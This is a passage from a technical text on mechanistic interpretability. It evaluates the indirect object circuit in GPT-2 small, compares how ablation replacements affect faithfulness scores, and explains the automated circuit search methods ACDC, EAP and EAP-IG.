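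Patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences that changed the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8%. This suggests that only the position matters much at this stage, although *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) summarises the duplicate token heads as passing on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. The token signal may come from the second John's own vector, which encodes the word "John" from the start.

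Wang and colleagues also tested these early heads on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the network did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 ranked among the top five for the induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. So these six heads behave as described even on inputs very unlike the templates. The evidence is weaker for 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which affect the S-inhibition heads' keys and have less distinct attention patterns. Head 0.10 failed the random-token test. On web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the name's earlier occurrence.

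The last class consists of eight backup name mover heads, most of which copy names when the regular name movers are removed. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, list the position at which the subcircuit keeps each head:

| Class | Heads | Kept at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first John | record which word came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second John | find the earlier John |
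| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second John | find the word after the earlier John |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | mostly copy names if the name movers fail |

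Patching one head at a time finds far fewer of these heads. In one such experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), only seven heads had an effect more than two standard deviations from the mean: one name mover, three S-inhibition heads, one induction head and both negative heads. No duplicate token or previous token heads passed the threshold, so this list alone wouldn't explain how the network detects that John is repeated.

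### What the 1.1% leaves out

Each of the 26 heads is kept at a single position, which gives 26 (head, position) pairs. If these are 1.1% of all pairs, there are about 2,360 pairs in total, or 144 heads at roughly 16 positions. A longer sentence has more pairs, so the same 26 would be a smaller percentage even if the network solved the task in exactly the same way.

The count also leaves out the twelve MLP layers, the layer normalisation and the embeddings, which turn tokens into the network's starting vectors. Wang and colleagues kept all of these active at every position in the circuit. They had reason to focus on attention heads, since only heads can move information between positions, and the network could still do the task without any single MLP layer except the first. But removing all the MLP layers after the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the network preferred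 John. Removing the first MLP layer alone had a similar effect.

The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLP layers. If we also count each MLP layer at each position as a node, the subcircuit keeps about 220 of 2,560 nodes, or nearly 9%. Its share of the weights is much larger, because a GPT-2 MLP layer has about twice as many weights as the twelve heads beside it. The 1.1% is best understood as the share of information movement between positions that the subcircuit keeps. It is a poor measure of how much of the whole calculation the task needs.

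The experiment doesn't show what the MLP layers contribute, though. Removing eleven of the twelve could make GPT-2 small fail at almost any task, so the layers may do something specific to indirect objects or just keep the vectors in a form that later heads can use.

### The discarded heads and the network's mistakes

The subcircuit discards every output of 118 heads and keeps each of the other 26 at only one position. It replaces each discarded output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the template's grammar, and even that a head is outputting some name, but lose anything that varies with the particular names, places and objects.

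Zhang and colleagues found that this lost information helps explain when the network makes mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 generated sentences. The subcircuit chose the same name as the network on about 99% of the sentences the network got right. On the sentences the network got wrong, the subcircuit matched it only 15% of the time and otherwise chose the right name.

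The researchers then searched for discarded (head, position) pairs that would make the subcircuit reproduce the network's errors. They added 63, more than tripling the number of pairs, and tested the larger subcircuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the network got 225 wrong. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Because correct answers are so much more common than errors, the larger subcircuit matched the network on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers.

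Some of the added heads carry information about the object into the S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads took from the object's position with what they would have taken from the word "snack", this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 recovered errors. The rule of removing the repeated name gives the object no role, but in these sentences the object affects the choice of name.

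Others act at Mary's position, where the original subcircuit keeps no heads. Five first-layer heads change Mary's vector, which changes the name movers' keys. Patching only those keys into the original subcircuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. So Wang and colleagues' reason for setting the keys aside may hold for the average sentence, but it fails for some of the errors. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the subcircuit as duplicate token heads, but only at the second John.

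### Other words, other sentences and the weights

The subcircuit also doesn't explain why the network outputs a name at all. The logit difference can't measure this, and the altered sentences don't reveal it either, because they also call for a name. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that make the answer a country.

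This matters for predicting what GPT-2 small will write. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), a small study of 300 prompts, let the network continue freely and found that it wrote the right name first only 79.7% of the time. The templates differ from Wang and colleagues', so this isn't strictly comparable with the 99.3% for choosing between two names. The network failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. In five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. This may be because "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the driver", which would count as a failure even if the network strongly preferred Mary to John.

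The templates also limit where the subcircuit applies. Each template joins two first names with "and", repeats one of them, and ends in "to". Each name, place and object is a single token. If the sentence said "he gave a drink to" instead of "John gave a drink to", there would be no second John, so the subcircuit wouldn't specify where to keep its three duplicate token heads and four induction heads. Someone would have to define the subcircuit for such a sentence before testing whether it predicts the network's answer.

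The exact weights are lost only when the three-step rule replaces the heads. The rule outputs only a name, so it can't predict a logit difference of 3.56 or any other size. But it predicts which name the network will choose slightly better than the subcircuit does. On Zhang and colleagues' 26,000 test sentences, a rule that always gives the right name agrees with the network 99.1% of the time, while the subcircuit's agreement works out at 98.6%, counting both right and wrong answers. Running the subcircuit's 26 heads therefore doesn't help predict which name wins on these templates, but it is useful for predicting the size of the logit difference or the effect of changing a signal inside the network.

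### One kept head on ordinary text

A head kept in the circuit has the same weights on any text, so it may do something more general than its role in the task suggests. In the indirect object task, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the network hedge and so avoid large penalties for confident wrong predictions. They also found that the negative heads lower the logit of the next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggests a role beyond the task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text used to train GPT-2.

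They found that head 10.7's main role is to suppress copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely. Similarly, in the indirect object task, the name movers predict Mary, who has already been named, and 10.7 lowers her logit. Mary is the right answer, so this hurts performance on the task, but on ordinary text the head improves the network's predictions overall.

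McDougall and colleagues checked the first part of this account in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. They then measured how much of the head's effect the account explains by removing everything else the head does. Their trimmed version takes information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the network most strongly predicts will come next, and it can only lower the logits of those tokens. The rest of its output is replaced by an average. The share explained is

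$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{trimmed}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the network's normal predictions. In the numerator, the trimmed head replaces the original, and in the denominator, an average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head draws on left 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it does to the logits left 81.1%. So most of the unexplained part lies in what the head adds to the stream, rather than in where it attends.

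The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect, although most of the head's effect on the network's loss is direct. The trimmed head still gets its attention weights from the network, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when, or how strongly, it suppresses a token. Their results give some support to the hedging idea, since removing the head's direct effect shifted the network from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They caution that this could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

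The name "negative name mover" is accurate on the templates but too narrow, because the head lowers the logits of repeated words of many kinds. The 15 templates could not have revealed this, since the only copied words they test are names. The task's metric also doesn't measure whether such heads help the network on other text. Removing both negative heads from the subcircuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, which makes it better at the task, but removing head 10.7 from the network worsens its predictions on ordinary text.

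Head 10.7 may also be unusually easy to describe. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten learned features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Most of the 26 heads therefore probably have other jobs besides the one in the table, and a person who knows only that job can't predict what the head will do in other text.

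## What to put in place of the discarded part

Ablation requires a replacement for every signal from the discarded part. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a part's output, so no replacement is neutral.

A subcircuit's score can depend heavily on what replaces the discarded part. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 26 indirect object heads with three replacements. Rescaled faithfulness was 0.956 with average signals, 0.906 with constants fitted to keep the output close to the whole network's, and 0.644 with signals from another prompt.

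### Zero

The simplest replacement is zero, so that the discarded part adds nothing, but later parts may depend on what it adds on average. Suppose the discarded part outputs 9 on half the prompts and 11 on the rest, and a later part subtracts 10 from that output. The result is normally −1 or 1. Replacing the output with zero makes the result −10, which is far outside its usual range, even though the only information lost is whether the output was 9 or 11.

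Wang and colleagues decided against zero for this reason and because it gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, but uses it for the main measurements and repeats them with mean values as a check.

Replacing the discarded part with zeros can make a subcircuit look better or worse than other replacements do. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had found for a prediction, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with the rest set to zero, and in 3% with the rest replaced by signals from other inputs. The paper doesn't treat the higher figure as evidence for using zeros, because some discarded parts normally lower the logit of the predicted token. Zeroing them removes that effect entirely, so the logit can end up higher than in the whole network.

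In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using zeros had the opposite effect. With means on the discarded edges, the subcircuits' accuracy was between 14% and 68% on the inputs they came from. With zeros, it fell to almost nothing in models with at least 410 million parameters. Zeroing whole nodes instead of single edges gave an accuracy of 35–90%. Both high and low scores obtained with zeros are therefore hard to interpret.

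### Averages over reference prompts

Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over a set of reference prompts. In the example with 9 and 11, the mean is 10, so the later part gets 0, midway between its usual values. This removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts determines which information is removed.

Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because the task's own sentences all repeat a name. Averaging over those would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which the subcircuit is supposed to detect for itself. They averaged over each template separately because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

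They averaged over only about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as the average includes more sentences, perhaps because an average over few sentences still contains traces of particular names.

A mean can also be a value that the network never produces. Suppose a discarded signal $b$ is always 0 or 1, and a later part computes $|b - 0.5|$. The result is 0.5 either way. But if $b$ is 0 and 1 equally often, replacing it with its mean of 0.5 changes the result to 0. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means to validate its subcircuits but acknowledges objections to this method, including that means can affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the network needs.

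### Signals from another prompt

Resampling replaces the signal with the one the same part produced on another prompt, often called the donor. In the $|b - 0.5|$ example, the replacement is then 0 or 1, and the later part gives the right result.

Each stand-in is now a value that the network really produces, but it may not fit with the kept signals, which come from a different prompt. It also adds noise. If a discarded signal $b$ simply adds to the output, replacing it with its mean leaves an average squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(b)$. Replacing it with the signal $b'$ from an independent donor leaves

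$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b - b')^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$$

which is twice as much. These errors cancel when we average the output itself, so in this additive case the two stand-ins would give the same average logit difference. For the indirect object subcircuit they give 0.956 and 0.644. Most of that gap must therefore come from later parts that respond to the stand-ins in a less simple way.

Signals from a donor also carry information about the donor's answer. Miller and colleagues tested a subcircuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for naming which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every signal with its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used signals from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport, it was never right, because those signals favoured the wrong sport. So under resampling, a subcircuit may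 have to overcome evidence for a wrong answer as well as work without the discarded part.

How much information resampling removes depends on the donor. In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues described earlier, the donor differs from the original only at the second "John". Attention heads can't use later words, so every signal before that word is identical in both sentences, and replacing a discarded part's signal there changes nothing. The subcircuit therefore keeps everything the full network has computed at "Mary" and the first "John", which it wouldn't with a donor that has three unrelated names.

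*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found it much easier to get good scores with patching than with means, and free information of this kind may be one reason. But the subcircuits found with patching were unsatisfying on inspection, and using means gave much more complete ones.

Miller and colleagues show with a very small transformer that the choice of stand-in can determine which subcircuit is correct. The transformer was compiled rather than trained, from a program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information that one edge carries from the input to an attention head is the position of each character. The subcircuit needs this edge if the stand-in is zero, which destroys that information, but not if the stand-in is resampled from another prompt, because positions are the same in every prompt.

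Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods against a list of the edges needed when the discarded part is set to zero. All three methods used resampling instead, and they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the list of edges needed under resampling, and had all three work on edges, each method recovered the correct subcircuit perfectly.

### The constant that does the least damage

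Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a stand-in can harm performance. Deletion removes information that the original signal carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put the network into a state that never arose in training. Only deletion should count when measuring how much a part matters.

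Their method, optimal ablation, replaces part $A$ with the constant that keeps the output closest to the whole network's:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[L\big(M(x \mid do(A = a)),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the task distribution and $L$ measures how different two outputs are. Li and Janson use the KL divergence for $L$ in their subcircuit experiments. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For a subcircuit, they fit one constant for each node with discarded edges.

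No stand-in that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant, $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the constant $a$. A stand-in drawn at random, as in resampling from an unrelated prompt, has an average loss of $\mathbb{E}[g(a)]$, which can't be below the minimum, $g(a^*)$. The result also covers zero and the overall mean, since both are constants. It doesn't strictly cover the means used by Wang and colleagues, because those depend on the prompt's template.

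Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer separately on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. They attribute the extra loss from the other three methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

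The differences were also large for whole subcircuits. At 1,000 edges, the best subcircuits they found under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower loss than the best under resampling.

The subcircuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looks better under optimal ablation. The best subcircuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other stand-ins, automatic search found smaller subcircuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because the manual subcircuit came from a careful study of the network and so probably contains the important parts. But this assumes that the manual subcircuit is good, which the test is partly meant to establish.

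The low losses also call for caution, because the fitted constants can contain a lot about the task even though they contain nothing about the particular prompt. Every sentence in $D$ repeats a name and calls for a name next, and the constants can include both facts. Wang and colleagues chose their reference sentences specifically to remove the repetition. A low loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the kept parts are enough when the best constants replace the discarded parts, but the network may never produce that combination of values itself.

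### One subcircuit, many scores

The choice of stand-in is one of six that Miller and colleagues identify in tests of faithfulness. A researcher also chooses how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and whether to ablate them at every token position or only at some. The researcher can start from the original prompt and remove its signals, or start from the altered prompt and put original signals back, and can intervene on either the subcircuit or the rest of the network. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compare made the same six choices.

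They varied three of these choices for the indirect object subcircuit, starting from the 87% that Wang and colleagues got by replacing nodes with means and keeping each head only at its own token position. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination, the subcircuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

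Wang and colleagues describe their subcircuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so replacing edges at those positions is the test that best matches their claim. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means the subcircuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary…, John") than when it came second. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers who had used a different test might have found a different subcircuit, and so given a different account of the algorithm.

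### When the worse subcircuit gets the higher score

An uncertain score would matter less if it still ranked subcircuits correctly, which Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Replacing the discarded signals changes the inputs to the kept parts, which then compute under conditions unlike those in the whole network. The researchers call this context distortion, and their concern is that a subcircuit might score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals, rather than because it closely matches what the network does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) had already found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal states away from their natural range, which can be harmless or seriously misleading depending on the network.

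Geng and colleagues studied four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect object task, and ten artificial transformers whose mechanisms are known. For each, they took the published or known subcircuit and swapped between one part and 75% of its parts for the same number of discarded ones. This gave them many subcircuits of equal size, so none could do better just by keeping more of the network.

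Each subcircuit $S$ got a faithfulness score on 100 prompts, with stand-ins of type $a$:

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the output probabilities of the whole network and the subcircuit, and a score closer to zero is better. On 100 other prompts, the researchers measured $Q(S)$, the share of answers on which the subcircuit agrees with the whole network, including the network's mistakes. A pair is misranked if one subcircuit, $B$, predicts the answers better, but the other, $W$, gets the higher score:

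$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

The rate of misranking depended heavily on the stand-in. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence that gives a starting year and has to complete a later one. Here $Q$ is the share of completions that are later than the starting year. Among pairs of altered subcircuits, resampling misranked 4.4%, means 6.2% and zero 53.4%. Choosing at random would misrank at most half of the pairs on average, so the score under zero was worse than chance on this set. The subcircuits it wrongly ranked higher had a $Q$ that averaged 25.5 percentage points below that of the subcircuits they were paired with.

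Replacing the discarded part with zeros sometimes gave more accurate rankings than replacing it with means. In the indirect object task, resampling misranked 6.1% of such pairs, zeros 19.5% and means 24.7%. When Geng and colleagues compared the published subcircuit with its altered versions, means misranked 33.9% of pairs and zeros 3.9%.

The problem also arose among subcircuits found by search methods. Geng and colleagues ran four automatic methods on the four language model tasks and compared subcircuits found by the same method. With resampling, misranking rates ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% across methods. Pooled over the methods, the rates were 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zero. Under resampling, scores based on logits or probabilities did about as badly as those based on KL divergence.

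These rates give little indication of how much a wrong choice lowers $Q$. In the search results under resampling, each method's average loss in $Q$ was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Each $Q$ came from 100 prompts with three donors each, so a gap of one point corresponds to three runs out of 300. Some of the reversals may therefore be sampling noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the large losses under zero ablation.

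To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and differed by at least half a point in $Q$. They then restored the whole network's own signals on some of the discarded connections, leaving the subcircuits unchanged. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically those leading into a single node.

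The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some of the successes may be due to chance, although the check on new prompts makes this less likely. The restored signals may also supply information that the subcircuit couldn't compute on its own. For that reason, Geng and colleagues treat restoration as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a better score.

A more basic limitation is that $Q$ itself uses resampling. It defines the better subcircuit as the one that agrees more with the network when signals from other prompts fill the gaps. A faithfulness score that also uses resampling has a built-in advantage in predicting this. The contrast between 4.4% and 53.4% therefore shows that the two stand-ins often rank subcircuits differently, but not that resampling is the more accurate one. Any test of which is more accurate would also need a stand-in, because a subcircuit has no output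 until something fills the gaps.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for the indirect object task, the replacement method changed which subcircuits scored closer to the ideal of 1. When the discarded part was replaced with means, the manual subcircuit scored 0.956, while subcircuits of roughly 260 edges from an automatic search averaged 1.486. With resampling, the manual subcircuit scored 0.644 and the automatic ones 1.002.

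*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that even a scientific conclusion can depend on what replaces the discarded part. With resampled values, subcircuits had a small advantage on the kind of input used to find them, which looked like specialisation. The advantage disappeared with zeros and wasn't statistically significant with means.

### Which stand-in for which prediction

If the subcircuit only needs to predict which name comes next, assuming that a name does, there is good reason to replace the discarded part's signals with their means over sentences that also call for a name, as Miller and colleagues recommend. If the subcircuit should also explain why the network outputs a name at all, they recommend replacing the signals with zero, because this removes the shared expectation of a name. But it also removes every other offset that later parts rely on. Means over ordinary text might work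 better, since they would mostly remove the expectation of a name while keeping the signals near their usual size.

Resampling is useful for finding out how far a prediction might be off. Running the subcircuit with many donors gives a range of outputs for the same prompt, which is closer to the probabilistic abstraction that Jenner has in mind than a single average is. If the right name wins with every donor, the prediction is fairly safe against the variation that those donors contain. The range can still be too wide, because donor signals are independent of the kept ones, whereas in a normal run the two vary together. (Causal scrubbing narrows the choice of donors by using a stated hypothesis about what each part computes.)

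Optimal ablation is most informative when a subcircuit fails. If even the best constants leave a large loss, the discarded part must carry information about the prompt that the prediction depends on. A small loss is weaker evidence that the subcircuit is sufficient, because the fitted constants may account for some of its performance.

None of these replacements makes the indirect object subcircuit good at predicting the network's mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the subcircuit reproduced about 15% of the mistakes with means and 10.0% with optimal constants. Resampling raised this to 40.6%, but lowered agreement on the network's correct answers to 91.2%. Picking one of the two names at random would reproduce half of the mistakes, so resampling probably raised the figure more by making the subcircuit less reliable than by better capturing why the network goes wrong.

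## How much of the graph to keep, and how to search for it

Discarding more of the graph makes a subcircuit smaller but usually makes its predictions worse, so researchers have to trade size against fidelity. Li and Janson write this trade as a single minimisation. If $C$ is the set of kept edges, the best subcircuit is

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L\big(M_C(x),\,M(x)\big) + R(C)\Big]$$

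Here $M_C(x)$ is the output with every edge outside $C$ ablated, $L$ measures its distance from the whole network's output, and $R(C)$ is a penalty that grows with the size of $C$. In the simplest case, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of kept edges, so an edge is worth keeping only if dropping it would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$. The researcher has to choose $\lambda$, because nothing in the network determines it.

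### The curve of size against fidelity

Repeating the search with many different penalties per edge gives a curve of faithfulness or loss against the share of edges kept. The useful subcircuits are those for which no other is both smaller and more faithful.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report several points of this kind for a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. The model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument. Other researchers had described a subcircuit for this task by hand. The table compares it with subcircuits found by ACDC, an automatic search explained below. In each case, signals from altered prompts replace those from the parts left out.

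| Subcircuit | Edges | Share of edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1,377 | 100% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Heads chosen by hand, all connections between them | 464 | 34% | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 19% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, using logit difference | 98 | 7% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Edges chosen by hand | 37 | 2.7% | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 2.5% | 1.2 | −1.7 |

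The 98-edge subcircuit does better than the 464-edge one on both measures, so keeping more of the graph doesn't help if the extra edges are the wrong ones. The two smallest subcircuits are very similar, which Conmy and colleagues take as a sign that the search works. But on average both score a wrong argument name above the right one, while the whole network scores the right one higher. Using either subcircuit to predict the network's output would often give the wrong answer.

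Hanna and colleagues look for subcircuits that have 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the network's performance. In GPT-2 small, that is about 325 to 650 edges. The 85% threshold is a convention, and a better stopping point depends on what the subcircuit is meant to predict. To predict which name scores highest, one could add edges until ablating the rest changes the scores by less than the subcircuit's margin on the prompts that matter.

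### Why searches take shortcuts

Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. These edges have $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets, a number with 9,781 digits, so nobody can test them all. Finding the smallest faithful subcircuit is also computationally hard, unlike some problems with as many candidates that still have fast solutions.

In a hypothetical network, each of many heads sends a 1 on some prompts and a 0 on the others. The network outputs the sum of these signals, capped at 1. On every prompt at least one head sends a 1, so the full network always outputs 1. If we replace the discarded heads' signals with zeros, a subcircuit matches the full network on every prompt if and only if it keeps, for each prompt, at least one head that sends a 1.

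Finding the fewest such heads is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most experts believe none exists. A method that always found the smallest faithful subcircuit quickly would also solve set cover quickly, so one is very unlikely to exist.

This is a worst-case result, and the subcircuits in GPT-2 small may be much easier to find than those in a network designed to be difficult. But a search that returns 400 edges doesn't prove that 300 would have been too few.

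### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates the patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the logits. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one:

1. Replace the edge's signal with its value on an altered prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence from the whole network's output.
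3. If the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The threshold acts as the penalty $\lambda$. In the Greater-Than task, one run kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the subcircuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. However, Conmy and colleagues' version of that subcircuit has 262 edges, so the run left out about three quarters of it.

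On the indirect object task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a subcircuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. The run used 50 sentences from a single template and a graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values, and it took eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 kept 443 of 32,923 edges. (The total of 32,923 is 432 more than Hanna and colleagues' count, three for each of the 144 heads, probably because it includes the links from each head's queries, keys and values to its own output.) The larger subcircuit included the negative name movers, which the nine-head version lacked. It also included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that aren't among the 26 heads.

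The threshold limits the damage from each removal but hardly limits the total. If ACDC removes $n$ edges and each removal raises the KL divergence by less than $\tau$, the final divergence is below $n\tau$. For 32,480 removals with $\tau = 0.00398$, that bound is about 129. Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual indirect object subcircuit has a divergence of 0.44, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice, and researchers have to measure the final subcircuit's divergence separately.

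ACDC also never reconsiders an edge it has removed. Suppose that heads $a$ and $b$ both send a 1, the output is $\min(1, a+b)$, and removing an edge replaces its value with zero, so either head alone is enough. If ACDC tests $a$ first, it removes $a$ because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep $b$. If it tests $b$ first, it keeps $a$ instead. Either circuit is small and faithful, but it leaves out one of the network's two ways of getting the answer. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one of their tasks.

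The choice of metric causes a different error. When ACDC is run to keep the logit difference high, removing a negative name mover looks like an improvement, so ACDC never found these heads at any threshold in such runs. The subcircuit's logit difference can also exceed the whole network's. In one run it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, sometimes below the network's value and sometimes above it. KL divergence avoids the bias because it counts a change in either direction as an error.

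### Scoring all the edges at once

ACDC runs the network at least once for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

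$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and altered prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input on the original prompt. The gradient gives the effect of a very small change in that input, and the formula assumes that the effect of the full change is proportional. All edges into $v$ share the same gradient, so a single backward pass is enough for the whole graph. The method then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their sign.

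ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues describe the compute ACDC needs as exponential in the number of nodes, which overstates the difference between ACDC and EAP. EAP still needs far less compute, because its number of passes doesn't grow with the graph.

EAP's scores only roughly estimate the true patching effects, accounting for only about 27% of their variation on the Python documentation task ($R^2 = 0.27$). Yet EAP recovered the manual subcircuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Ranking edges doesn't require accurate estimates if the important edges stand out clearly. On the indirect object task, only six edges outside the manual subcircuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges improved the results further on the documentation task.

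EAP can miss an effect completely where the loss is flat. In the example with $\min(1, a+b)$, the two signals add up to 2, so a small change in either one leaves the output at 1. Both edges score zero, even though removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Patching each edge exactly, but separately, would also miss the effect. ACDC detects it because it tests $b$ after removing $a$.

KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the network runs normally. Its gradient there is also zero, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP therefore needs a metric such as the logit difference, which has the drawbacks already described.

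Hanna and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the altered prompt and the original one. They call this EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors for the words of the original and altered prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps, which Hanna and colleagues set to 5. If $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, their sum is below the cap at the first two steps, so the gradient with respect to each signal is 1 at those steps and 0 at the other three. Averaging over the five steps gives each edge a score of size 0.4, so both edges are likely to stay.

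EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, regardless of the number of edges. Its blended inputs don't correspond to real sentences, since a point halfway between "John" and "Sally" is not a word, so the gradients may come from states the network never reaches on ordinary text. In Hanna and colleagues' tests on six tasks, EAP-IG's subcircuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, but patching every edge exactly sometimes did better than both.

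Hanna and colleagues got more faithful subcircuits by selecting edges greedily than by taking the edges with the highest scores. Like Syed and colleagues, they use the absolute values of the scores, so that edges that make the right answer less likely can stay in.

### Learning which edges to keep

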